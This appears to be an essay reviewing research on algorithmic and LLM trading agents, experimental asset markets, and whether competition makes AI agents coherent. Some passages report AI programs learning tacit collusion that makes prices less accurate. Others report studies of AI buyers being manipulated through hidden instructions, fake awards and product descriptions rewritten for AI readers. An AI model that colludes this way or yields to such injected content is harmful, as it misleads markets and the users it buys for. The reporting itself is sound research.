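Much larger errors have occurred when programs reacted to one another. On May 6, 2010, an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. According to American regulators, the program was set to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold even faster.

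During the flash crash, the main American share indexes fell by about 5 percent within minutes, on top of earlier losses, and shares in a few large companies briefly sold for a cent. A five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices, and most prices recovered within about half an hour. Chaboud and colleagues had found that currency algorithms often follow similar strategies without harming market quality on average, but a rare event like the flash crash could easily fail to show up in such an average.

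### Less reason to do research

Fast traders may make prices less accurate by discouraging research. In the earlier example, an analyst had to make 2 a share to cover the cost of studying a company. If fast traders detect her orders and push the price up by 1 before she finishes buying, she needs to find a share underpriced by 3 instead of 2.

In *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), Brian Weller measured how much of a share's response to a company's earnings comes before the announcement. For example, if the announcement will eventually take a share from 100 to 110, investors' research might already have brought the price to 106 the day before. Weller found that a one-standard-deviation increase in algorithmic trading reduced the information in prices before announcements by 9 to 13 percent. In the example, that would lower the price the day before to about 105.3.

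Weller's finding is compatible with the evidence on high-frequency trading, because computers can adjust prices to an announcement within milliseconds and also make it less profitable to work out the news a month beforehand. The second effect matters more to an investor who buys during that month.

### An arbitrage that speed cannot close

Some arbitrage opportunities last for years because they require a lot of capital. Covered interest parity is the rule that a dollar deposit should earn the same as a deposit in another currency when the depositor fixes in advance the exchange rate for converting the money back. For yen, it requires that

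1 + i($) = (1 + i(¥)) × S / F

where i($) and i(¥) are the two interest rates, S is today's price of a dollar in yen, and F is the price that traders agree today for an exchange in a year.

If the dollar interest rate is 2 percent, the yen rate is zero and a dollar costs 100 yen today, the one-year forward rate F should be about 98.04 yen per dollar. If it is 97.80 instead, a bank can borrow $100 at 2 percent, change it into 10,000 yen, deposit the yen for a year and convert them back at 97.80. It gets $102.25, repays $102 and keeps 25 cents.

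Before 2008 such gaps were close to zero for the major currencies. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018), in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, found that the gaps in this market, one of the largest in the world, averaged roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year between 2010 and 2016. Neither trading costs nor the risk of default could explain them.

The main obstacle seems to be bank regulation. Since the financial crisis, banks have had to fund a minimum share of all their assets, even very safe ones, with shareholders' money. If that share is 3 percent and shareholders want a 10 percent return on it, a trade must earn at least 0.30 percentage points, so a gap of 0.25 points stays open. Du and her coauthors found that the gaps were especially large for contracts that would be on banks' books at the end of a quarter, when banks report their balance sheets. Faster computers would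 not remove that pattern, since slow or careless trading would not produce it.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Newer trading programs can develop their own strategies by trial and error, which might let them find profits that their programmers missed. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where such programs were given an asset's value and traded the asset against less informed investors. The programs could not communicate, and each was designed to maximize only its own profit. They still learned to trade less than they would have under competition, which raised their profits and made prices less accurate.

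They used Q-learning, the method behind the price-setting programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest result and ρ is the weight on future profit. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it tries one at random, but less and less often over time.

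Two trading programs can each earn more if both trade less. Suppose both have information that an asset is worth 100, and its price is 40 plus the total number of units they buy. If they compete, each buys 20, the price is 80 and each earns 400. If each buys only 15, the price is 70 and each earns 450. But either could then earn about 506 by buying 22.5 while the other still buys 15.

When there is little random trading by others, the programs can deter this by reacting to the previous price. In the example, a program that buys 22.5 pushes the price to 77.5. If both programs then buy 20 each for the next two rounds, the first program gains 56 and then loses 100. The simulated programs learned to do this. They ignored small price changes, but after a larger one they traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again. They earned about 10 percent more than they would have under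 competition. The extra profit disappeared when Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs.

With a lot of random trading, the previous price is too weak a sign of what the other program did for this to work. The programs still traded cautiously, this time because of a bias in how they learn. In a simplified example that ignores future profit, cautious trading always earns 8, while aggressive trading is equally likely to earn 60 or lose 40, for an average of 10. A program starts with the correct estimate of 10 for aggressive trading and gives each new result a weight of 0.1. One loss lowers the estimate to 5, so the program switches to cautious trading and seldom discovers that 5 is too low. One gain raises the estimate to 15, so the program keeps trading aggressively and gets more results that can correct the error. Programs therefore tend to correct estimates that are too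 high but can keep ones that are too low.

Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity." It is profitable only because every program makes the same mistake. When the researchers forced one program to trade more aggressively for a round, it earned more at the expense of the second program, which did not retaliate. A firm with a better program could therefore exploit the rest.

In an earlier draft, Dou and colleagues argue that no firm would want to upgrade its trading program, because its rivals would upgrade too until little profit was left for anyone. This seems unlikely, given how much trading firms have spent to be a few milliseconds faster than their rivals. The leader can profit until the others catch up, even if all of them end up worse off. Collusion that relies on retaliation may be harder to break, since even a firm with a better program could lose profits if it undercut the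 others and they retaliated.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, which these programs don't have. The objection to the word is fair, but the simulated prices are still less accurate. Colliard describes a related problem in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*. The programs he studied with Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo stop experimenting too soon and settle on uncompetitive prices.

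It is harder to say whether real trading programs behave this way. Dou and colleagues' main simulations have only two informed programs, both running the same algorithm, and their strategies took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to stabilize. At one round a second, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years. Firms can train programs much faster in their own simulations, but a real market may change before the programs have learned to collude in it.

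### Arbitrage in prediction markets

Arbitrage is easier to see in prediction markets, because simple arithmetic shows when their prices conflict. On Polymarket, an online exchange for bets on future events, a "yes" share pays $1 if an outcome happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of three candidates will win, one "yes" share on each candidate will pay $1 in total, and one "no" share on each will pay $2. Anyone who buys either set for less than it will pay is certain to profit.

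Estimates of how much traders have made in this way differ widely. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) put the total at about $40 million for markets that ended between April 2024 and April 2025. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) found only about $290,000 for the same year, and $1.12 million over a longer period.

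Most of this difference comes from which trades each paper counts. Saguillo and colleagues include purchases that a trader spread over many minutes, and sets that leave out very unlikely outcomes. Gebele and colleagues count only complete sets assembled within ten minutes, or within about ten seconds if the trader then converted them into other assets. They also exclude the $10.6 million of the larger estimate that came from "yes" and "no" shares in the same outcome, because Polymarket automatically matches those prices. A trader who buys slowly or skips an outcome takes some risk, so the larger estimate probably includes profits that were not certain. The smaller one probably misses some slow but successful arbitrageurs.

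Gebele and colleagues also found a way to test why gaps persist. Polymarket lets traders convert a set of "no" shares into cash immediately, but buyers of a set of "yes" shares have to wait for the result. If a set of "yes" shares costs 97 cents and the election is a year away, the return is about 3 percent, which is less than a savings account might pay. In order-book data from April and May 2026, there were 2,098 episodes in which traders could have made a profit after fees on the "yes" side, and only 36 on the "no" side. The logic and the exchange are the same on both sides, so the most likely explanation is the delay in getting money out.

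Competition seems to have reduced profits where conversion is possible. The median profit per conversion was about $1 until July 2024, but about 8 cents by early 2026.

In basketball markets, the remaining opportunities are even smaller. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) examined 173 games and found only seven usable gaps within single markets, typically lasting 3.6 seconds. It found another 290 between related markets, for example when a bet that a team would win by a wide margin cost more than a bet that it would win at all. These typically returned about 1 percent. In three quarters of them, a trader could buy only about 15 shares on average, for a profit of around 15 cents. The study checked prices only every few seconds, so it would have missed the briefest gaps.

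Eliminating these gaps makes prices coherent but not necessarily accurate. Prices that add up to $1 can still be too high for one candidate and too low for another. To correct them, a trader has to know more about the election and risk money on the result.

### Language models in live markets

Language models might be able to supply such judgment, since they can read company reports and news as well as prices. Researchers have tested them in laboratory markets, but by 2026 thousands were also trading at live prices, some with real money. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two large groups in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded 12 speculative cryptocurrencies for three weeks with their owners' money. Only 16 percent made a profit, though a 2.3 percent fee on every trade made that difficult. The agents also tended to act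 together. At one point, 1,544 bought the same token within an hour.

The second group traded crypto futures from June to August 2026, mostly in simulated accounts at live prices. Over four days in August, these agents made money on 41 percent of their completed trades, compared with 50 percent for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. They also handled risk badly, typically borrowing enough to multiply their gains and losses by five whether the asset was calm or nearly six times as volatile. Their bets depended heavily on how people had set up the system. The user's risk setting largely determined how much an agent borrowed. A list of recent gainers showed only the top three assets, and agents were 1.75 times as likely to buy the third-ranked asset as the fourth.

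Others report better results, but on thinner evidence. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated account that gained 34.5 percent between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4 percent. But this is one account over less than six months, it had a larger fall than the fund during that time, and it used fixed rules as a fallback for its language models. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a live contest in American shares with simulated money and finds that models often explain finance well but trade poorly.

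Barton and colleagues also tested whether better models would have made better decisions. They gave three models 416 situations recorded from live trading and found no measurable difference in decision quality. In a related test, they gave each model the same situation three times and required it to choose a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 percent of situations, while two Qwen models did so in 90 to 95 percent. Some of these changes may be harmless, because more than one trade can fit a user's loosely worded strategy. Claude's greater consistency did not lead to better trades in this test, since all three models picked trades about as well as chance.

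## How language-model agents behave in experimental markets

In a live market we seldom know what an asset is worth, so it is hard to tell whether a language model that lost money judged badly or was unlucky. In an experimental market, researchers set the asset's value and can measure how far prices stray from it. When they fill such markets with language models, some models price the asset almost perfectly, while others produce bubbles as large as human traders do.

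### Forecasting other forecasters

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, rebuilt a market that the economist Cars Hommes and his coauthors had run with people. Six traders forecast the price of a share over 50 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 3 per period and cash earns 5 percent, so the share's fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. The actual price depends on the forecasts:

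price now = (average forecast of next period's price + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 193 if everyone forecasts 200. Traders know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula that converts forecasts into a price. They earn 1,300 points for an exact forecast, fewer for a less accurate one, and none if they miss by 7 or more. The experiment therefore rewards them for predicting the price, even if it differs from the asset's fundamental value.

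People formed bubbles in five of six markets, and prices peaked on average at about 13 times fundamental value. (Saxena and colleagues count a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row as a bubble.) They then tested 15 language models, each trading only with copies of itself:

- Five formed bubbles. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Ai2's OLMO-Think and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did so in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40 percent of runs.
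- Seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. GPT-4o Mini, for example, overpriced the share by 26 percent on average.
- Three kept the price at or very near 60: GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash.

A market can stay calm even when its traders don't understand the asset. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering, but not when the researchers turned its reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability to project a trend aggressively to form a bubble, while the most capable models work out the fundamental value instead.

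Forecasts can be correct even during a bubble. If everyone forecasts a price of 165 for the next period, the formula sets the current price at (165 + 3)/1.05 = 160. If everyone then forecasts 170.25, the next price is 165, as they expected. Forecasts can keep coming true in this way until they reach 1,000, the highest the experiment allows. But in most of the models' bubbles, prices rose faster than this, which suggests that the agents were chasing a trend. The main exception was o3.

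### When the better model earns less

Saxena and colleagues also ran a market with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. About half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini must have changed their usual forecasts in the runs with bubbles, because the price could not have risen much above 650 if both had kept forecasting 60.

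To study this change, the researchers put each of these two models into a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B:

| Sixth trader | Its average earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwen3-14B traders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 |

GPT-5 Mini prices the share correctly when it trades only with copies of itself, but here it earned less than the biased traders. Suppose the five Qwen traders forecast 200 for the next period and the sixth trader forecasts 60. The current price is then about 171. If the sixth trader had also forecast 60 for the current period, it would miss by 111 and earn nothing, while a trend-follower that had forecast 168 would miss by about 3 and earn about 1,040. The sixth trader is right about what the share is worth, but it has no way to bet on that value and wait for the price to reach it.

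GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash both eventually followed the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so gradually, at first blending the trend with the fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict the other traders' forecasts and based its own on them. It earned more but made the market less stable. With Gemini-3-Flash in the market, the price took about 5.9 periods to halve after a bubble peaked, compared with 8.6 when all six traders were Qwen3-14B. GPT-5 Mini made bubbles form more slowly.

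Gemini-3-Flash may have had an unfair advantage, because it sometimes referred to the price formula, which the researchers had not given it, and could identify the original experiment when asked. But GPT-5 Mini could identify the experiment too, so recognizing it was not enough to earn more. None of the models could correctly state how high the human bubbles had risen.

### Switching between rules of thumb

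Saxena and colleagues compare the two models' behavior to heuristic switching, an idea economists use to explain bubbles among people. In a heuristic switching model, traders choose among a few simple rules, such as "the price will return to its fundamental value" and "the last price change will repeat." They move toward the rules that have worked best recently. In a common version, which William Brock and Cars Hommes introduced, the share of traders using rule *h* is

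n(h) = e^(βU(h)) / Σ e^(βU(k))

where U(h) is the rule's recent performance, β measures how strongly traders respond to performance, and the sum runs over all the rules. If there are two rules, β is 1 and one rule leads by 2 points, 88 percent of traders use it.

Heuristic switching can lead traders away from the right price. As more of them follow the trend, they keep it going, which makes trend-following the more accurate rule. Unpopular rules can also return quickly, because this version of heuristic switching counts only recent performance. A rule that failed throughout a bubble can become popular again as soon as the bubble bursts. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, a strategy that has lost for a long time becomes so rare that it takes a long time to recover.

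### Traders who know the right price

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents buy and sell shares, whereas the traders in Saxena and colleagues' market only make forecasts. In most of Ouyang and Sui's markets, 20 copies of one model each start with 100 in cash and 4 shares. Each period, a share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. After 20 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share's fundamental value is therefore 14 in every period (the average payment of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05), and the agents' instructions include this information. Each period's orders go into a single auction, which fills them at the price that maximizes the number of shares traded. Agents can't borrow money or sell short.

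Pricing accuracy varied widely across the 14 models in the study, all released in 2024 or 2025. The root-mean-square error in prices was about 0.03 with DeepSeek V3 and 0.2 with Llama 3.3 70B, but 5.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 10.3 with GPT-4o Mini and 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B. The newer Llama model did far better than the older one, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek V3's low error may be less impressive than it looks, because its agents' portfolios stayed almost identical in value, which suggests that they hardly traded.

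Ouyang and Sui found two familiar human biases in the agents. One is the disposition effect, a tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Agents were about 4 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when the price was above their average purchase price. But some of this selling may have been sensible. Ouyang and Sui count the agents' initial shares as bought at 14 each, the fundamental value, so for an agent that has bought no others, a "gain" means the price is above fundamental value, which is a good time to sell.

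The evidence for the other bias, extrapolating from recent prices, is stronger. After a 10 percent price rise, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 4 percentage points, even though the share's value had not changed. They also tended to trade in line with their forecasts, more closely than human investors seem to. Acting on one's beliefs is part of being coherent, but an agent that does so loses more money when its beliefs are inaccurate.

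Many agents seem to have known that they were in a bubble. Ouyang and Sui had a language model score the agents' written plans, and during bubbles the plans more often described buying an overpriced share to resell it. Such a plan can be coherent, as in the earlier example of the informed trader who rode a bubble.

### How much instructions matter

Ouyang and Sui told all the agents in a market to give in to a particular bias or to resist it. The benchmark outcome, which appears to be an average price, was 16.96. Telling agents to chase trends raised it to 22.28, and telling them to resist trends lowered it to 15.44. A company could therefore make its trading agents more or less prone to bubbles by changing a few sentences in their instructions, without any competition between models.

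Encouraging a bias sometimes improved prices. When the researchers told agents to be more loss-averse, the price fell to 14.09, closer to fundamental value than under any instruction to resist a bias. Fear of losses probably offset the agents' enthusiasm for rising prices, so the market became more accurate even though nobody had corrected the agents' reasoning.

Earlier studies found calmer markets than the 2026 experiments did. According to Saxena and colleagues, Thomas Henning and his coauthors reported in 2025 that language models were less prone to bubbles than people, and Ji Wang, Yongxin Xu and Leping Zhang found that newer reasoning models traded on fundamental value. These results are compatible with the 2026 experiments, in which several models also kept prices near fundamental value. The newer experiments cover more models and mix them, and models that avoid bubbles when trading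 only with copies of themselves join bubbles in the mixed markets.

### Haggling over cents

Language models can also struggle in markets where bubbles are impossible. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Vernon Smith's double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. In theory, six trades should take place per round at a price of $2.00. The researchers ran ten markets of five rounds for each of three models:

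| Traders | Share of possible gains achieved, lowest and highest round | Typical distance of prices from $2.00 in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% | 11.7% |
| People in Smith's experiment | not reported | 3.5% |

Gode and Sunder's random bidders achieved about 99 percent of the possible gains, though in markets with different values and rules. GPT-5.4 agents did much worse, mainly because they usually improved their offers one cent at a time and seldom accepted anyone else's. If the best bid is $1.50 and the best ask is $2.50, closing the gap this way takes about 100 moves. Each round allowed only 300 turns, so many rounds ended before the agents had made all the worthwhile trades.

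More turns would probably have led to more trades. The instructions mentioned a limit on orders but apparently did not specify it, so agents could not easily judge when to stop haggling. The smallest of the three models ended closest to the competitive price, but Struski and colleagues did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size and are cautious about this result.

### Contests with real money

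Models have also lost money in public contests. In Alpha Arena, six models each started with $10,000 and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, ending in November 2025. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while GPT-5 came last with $4,126. All the models received the same prompts, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, so differences in instructions don't explain the ranking, though luck might.

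*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer contest in which six models each received $10,000 to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction market. All six lost between 16 and 31 percent over 57 days. The same models had an average loss of only about 1 percent on Polymarket, where they traded for about half as long and could search for their own bets.

A model can forecast well and still lose money. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a test in which leading models' probabilities were about as good as the market's, but the models did not break even. Suppose a share that pays 100 if an event happens has a fair value of 60, and traders can buy it at 61 or sell it at 59. A model that is no better informed than the market loses an average of 1 per trade, so it would do better not to trade.

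A single contest is also weak evidence of which model trades best. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models on American share prices from 2020, 2022 and 2026. Two runs of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, while the best and worst models of the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. In 91 runs, no model earned a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. The agents also did no better than random selections of shares from the same industries.

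Tests on old prices can make models look better than they are, because models may have memorized what happened. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers correlated with the actual movements at 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 and not clearly different from zero.

### Are models' choices consistent?

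Trading results depend on forecasting skill and luck as well as consistency, so some researchers test consistency directly. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of tasks and then do the one they chose. They counted preference cycles, the inconsistency that a simple money pump exploits. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles (correlation −0.67).

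Some of the weaker models tended to choose the option in a particular position, such as the first. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25, and no longer significant, for professional tasks such as work from finance or health care. Wang and colleagues prefer to include these models because choosing by position is itself incoherent. That seems right, since a dealer could exploit such a model by changing the order of the options. But part of the apparent gain in coherence then comes from no longer choosing by position.

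*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test and found no clear link between models' capability and their results. If a model prefers a week's holiday to a new bicycle, it should still prefer the holiday when the hotel gets better. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passes a comparison if it never becomes less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improves.

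On average, models passed 59.5 percent of the time. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6 percent of the time, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini 74.3 percent and the still smaller GPT-5.4 nano 58.2 percent. Reasoning raised the pass rates of all three but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

On this test, a single small dip counts as a failure, even if the model's choices mostly move in the right direction. But a model passes if it makes the same choice for all seven versions. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, 80.1 percent, and whose choices changed little as the outcomes improved.

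The two papers measure different things, so both can be right. More capable models seem to have fewer simple cycles, at least when choosing questions, but this does not mean all their choices fit one utility function. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares models' choices with their stated beliefs and also finds that the models can fall short of maximizing expected utility.

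The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some inconsistency is unavoidable, because a language model picks the answer most likely to follow the question rather than the option with the highest expected value. Suppose a model gives equal probability to three rankings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. A ranks above B in two of the three, B ranks above C in two, and C ranks above A in two. If we ask about each pair separately and the model gives the likelier answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle.

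Goldstein accepts that a model may avoid such cycles within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. A trading agent with a record of its past decisions may avoid them for the same reason. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that cycles become rarer in more capable models.

### Losers who stay in the market

None of these experiments tests whether competition removes incoherent agents. In Saxena and colleagues' market, each trader's forecast counts for a sixth of the average, no matter how little the trader has earned. Ouyang and Sui's agents can lose money and, with it, influence over the price, but a market lasts only 20 periods and every new one starts with equal wealth. Agents can learn from earlier periods of the same market, but their losses don't change the underlying model. Zhang and colleagues describe their contest as a form of natural selection, yet all six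 models kept trading for the full 57 days.

If Saxena and colleagues' markets had removed the lowest earners, which traders survived would have depended on who was there at the start. Among five Qwen3-14B traders, GPT-5 Mini earned the least and would have been removed first. In a market of only GPT-5 Minis, the price stays close to 60 and every trader earns nearly the maximum. A single newcomer that kept forecasting a bubble there would usually miss the price by more than 7 and earn nothing.

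## What the economic record implies for AI agents

A company that builds AI agents can retrain or replace a model that wastes money. Some writers on AI therefore expect capable agents to become coherent even though human traders have not. Experiments with AI marketplaces have mostly used agents that can't go bankrupt or multiply, so any forecast of how competition will change AI agents is an inference from how it has affected people and firms.

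### The case for coherence

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives Yudkowsky's version of the argument. In his example, an agent with circular preferences pays three $50 taxi fares to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, on to San Jose and back to Berkeley. The waste is obvious without decision theory. The agent or its programmers may notice it, or a training process that rewards good results may make the behavior rarer. Any process strong enough to produce a very capable agent should therefore remove such losses, as long as a better alternative is easy to find.

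Perfect coherence would take too much computing power, so Arbital predicts only that people won't be able to name a large inconsistency in a capable agent in advance. If a person can foresee a harmful mistake, the agent can foresee it too and fix it. Arbital allows that an inconsistency may survive if it does the agent no harm, or if the training process overlooks that kind.

Grace lists three ways an agent could become more coherent: it corrects itself, its makers correct it, or coherent rivals outcompete it. In her example, a shopping bot agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by switching to an evenings-only membership. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If the bot cares about its owner's money, it has a reason to correct itself.

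Grace works through self-correction and expects the other two routes to be similar, but says she has not thought them through. So competition, where economists have the most evidence, is one of the less developed parts of the case. She warns that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans still make the inconsistent Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have quickly done things that took evolution far longer. AI Impacts adds that the pressure may be too weak to matter in many cases.

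### What the theorems leave open

The theorems behind this case link the four axioms to expected utility. They don't prove that an agent who violates an axiom will lose anything, although people often claim they do. Only the money-pump arguments are meant to show such a loss, and the one for completeness is especially doubtful.

Suppose an agent has no preference between a light laptop and a powerful one, even when one of them is discounted by $20. The agent isn't indifferent, since an indifferent agent would take the discount. A dealer could try to exploit it by swapping its light laptop for the powerful one, and then the powerful one for a light laptop with a scratched lid. But the agent can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it knows which offers are coming and its other preferences are transitive, it can follow this rule without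 ever acting against a preference. It then avoids the loss but still doesn't maximize any expected utility function. Even a market that removed every agent that took this kind of loss would not remove this one.

Skeptics also argue that few people could exploit a very capable agent, and that a loss in one market gives it a reason to be careful there, not to rearrange all its preferences. To remove a cycle, the agent would also have to give up one of the preferences in it, which it may regard as a drawback.

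The taxi example partly answers the skeptics. The three drivers charge the normal fare and don't need to know about one another, so the agent can lose money without anyone setting out to exploit it. How much it loses depends on how ordinary sellers do business.

### A purchasing agent that goes in circles

Suppose a company's purchasing agent chooses among three data-storage services, A, B and C, which each cost 100 a month. It prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and it would pay up to 20 each time to switch to the one it prefers.

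If the services come only with one-year contracts, the agent picks one and pays 1,200, as a coherent buyer would. If it can switch every month for a fixed fee of 5, its circular preferences lead it to keep switching, which wastes 60 a year. Its owner may notice the fees and limit it to one switch a year. This saves 55 of the 60 but doesn't change the agent's preferences.

Suppose one seller owns all three services and uses a program to set the fee. The program raises the fee until the agent refuses, then settles at 20. The agent's owner now loses 240 a year, four times as much as before, and so has more reason to act. Sellers that learn can also expose cycles nobody knew about, because they try offers that fixed-price sellers never make.

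If several sellers offer all three services and arranging a switch costs them 1, they should undercut one another until the fee is about 1. The agent still keeps cycling through the services, but it loses only about 12 a year.

| How the services are sold | Loss per year | What the loss is likely to remove |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts | 0 | Nothing |
| Monthly switching for a fixed fee of 5 | 60 | The repeated switching |
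| One seller that learns | 240 | The switching, and perhaps the cycle or the agent |
| Competing sellers that learn | 12 | Very little |

The last row is an inference, because Laibson and Yariv's theorem about how competition protects people applies to those whose plans change over time, not to those with circular preferences.

This protection also depends on rivals selling the same thing. Laibson's (2018) lecture notes, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, describe a hypothetical man who wrongly believes that an apple will save his life. He still pays only the market price, but if he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, the farmer can charge him a fortune. A purchasing agent with a mistaken attachment to one supplier could be overcharged in the same way.

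### Mistakes that shopping agents make

AI shopping agents make simple mistakes that cost money. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models choose from a page of eight products in a mock online shop. When the products were identical except that one was 1 percent cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest product more than 63 percent of the time and GPT-4o about 25 percent. Choosing at random would have missed it 87.5 percent of the time.

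Paying more for an identical product is a dominated action, so this is fairly direct evidence of incoherence. Newer models made fewer such mistakes, as Arbital's argument would lead us to expect. But the improvement came from developers releasing new versions, not from older agents losing their money to better ones. The losses were also tiny, such as the 20 cents lost by missing a 1 percent discount on a $20 stapler.

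Other habits cost more. Moving a product from the bottom row of the page to the top affected the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 about as much as halving its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which some agents ordered meals or home repairs and others represented the businesses. When given the three best matches for a request, the top shopping agents got their customers close to the best possible deals. But every model strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time and seldom accepting the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

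Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to fool with fake awards or hidden instructions, yet in some conditions it always took the first offer. Resistance to one kind of exploitation evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to another. The marketplace owner could probably fix the first-offer problem by delivering all the offers at the same time. Agents would then choose better even with unchanged models, so developers would have less reason to correct them.

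### Sellers who profit from mistakes

Exploiting a mistake should be more profitable when millions of customers use copies of the same model, because a trick that works on one copy is likely to work on the rest. Allouah and colleagues had a seller's AI agent rewrite one product's description to appeal to AI buyers. On average, this raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points among GPT-4.1 buyers.

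Larger losses give buyers more reason to demand better agents, but sellers have no reason to teach buyers to avoid mistakes that profit the seller. Laibson calls this the "curse of education" and illustrates it with banks. Suppose an account costs a bank 100 a year to run, and half its customers carelessly run up 60 in extra fees. Competition pushes the basic price down to 70, at which the bank breaks even. Careless customers then pay 130 in total, while careful ones pay 70 and avoid the fees with effort they value at, say, 10. An honest bank that charged 100 and explained all this would not win the careless customers, because they would do better to stay with its rival and avoid the fees.

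If AI agents handled these accounts, an owner with a careful agent would save 50 a year compared with an owner with a careless one. So competition between buyers could favor better agents, even though competition between banks would not. Laibson's analysis of confused buyers suggests that adding more sellers may not help much. If buyers' errors in judging products follow a normal distribution, raising the number of sellers from 10 to 1 million reduces the markup by only about two thirds.

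People who learn from others can still be exploited in competitive trade. In *Money Pumps in the Market*, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler (2008) model buyers who ask one owner of a lottery ticket how it did, and buy a ticket if the answer is good. If a ticket costs 60 and has a 50 percent chance of paying 100, half of these buyers hear about a win and pay 60 for a ticket worth 50 on average. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that such people can lose money by speculating in an asset with no intrinsic value, though in a 2006 version of the paper, they add that the market limits these losses. An AI agent that relied on a few reviews could make the same mistake.

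### Do bad agents lose customers?

Losses remove bad agents only if owners notice the losses and switch agents. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested this by having Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 employees (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). The company ran the market four times. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent to use either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5.

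For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same person for $38.

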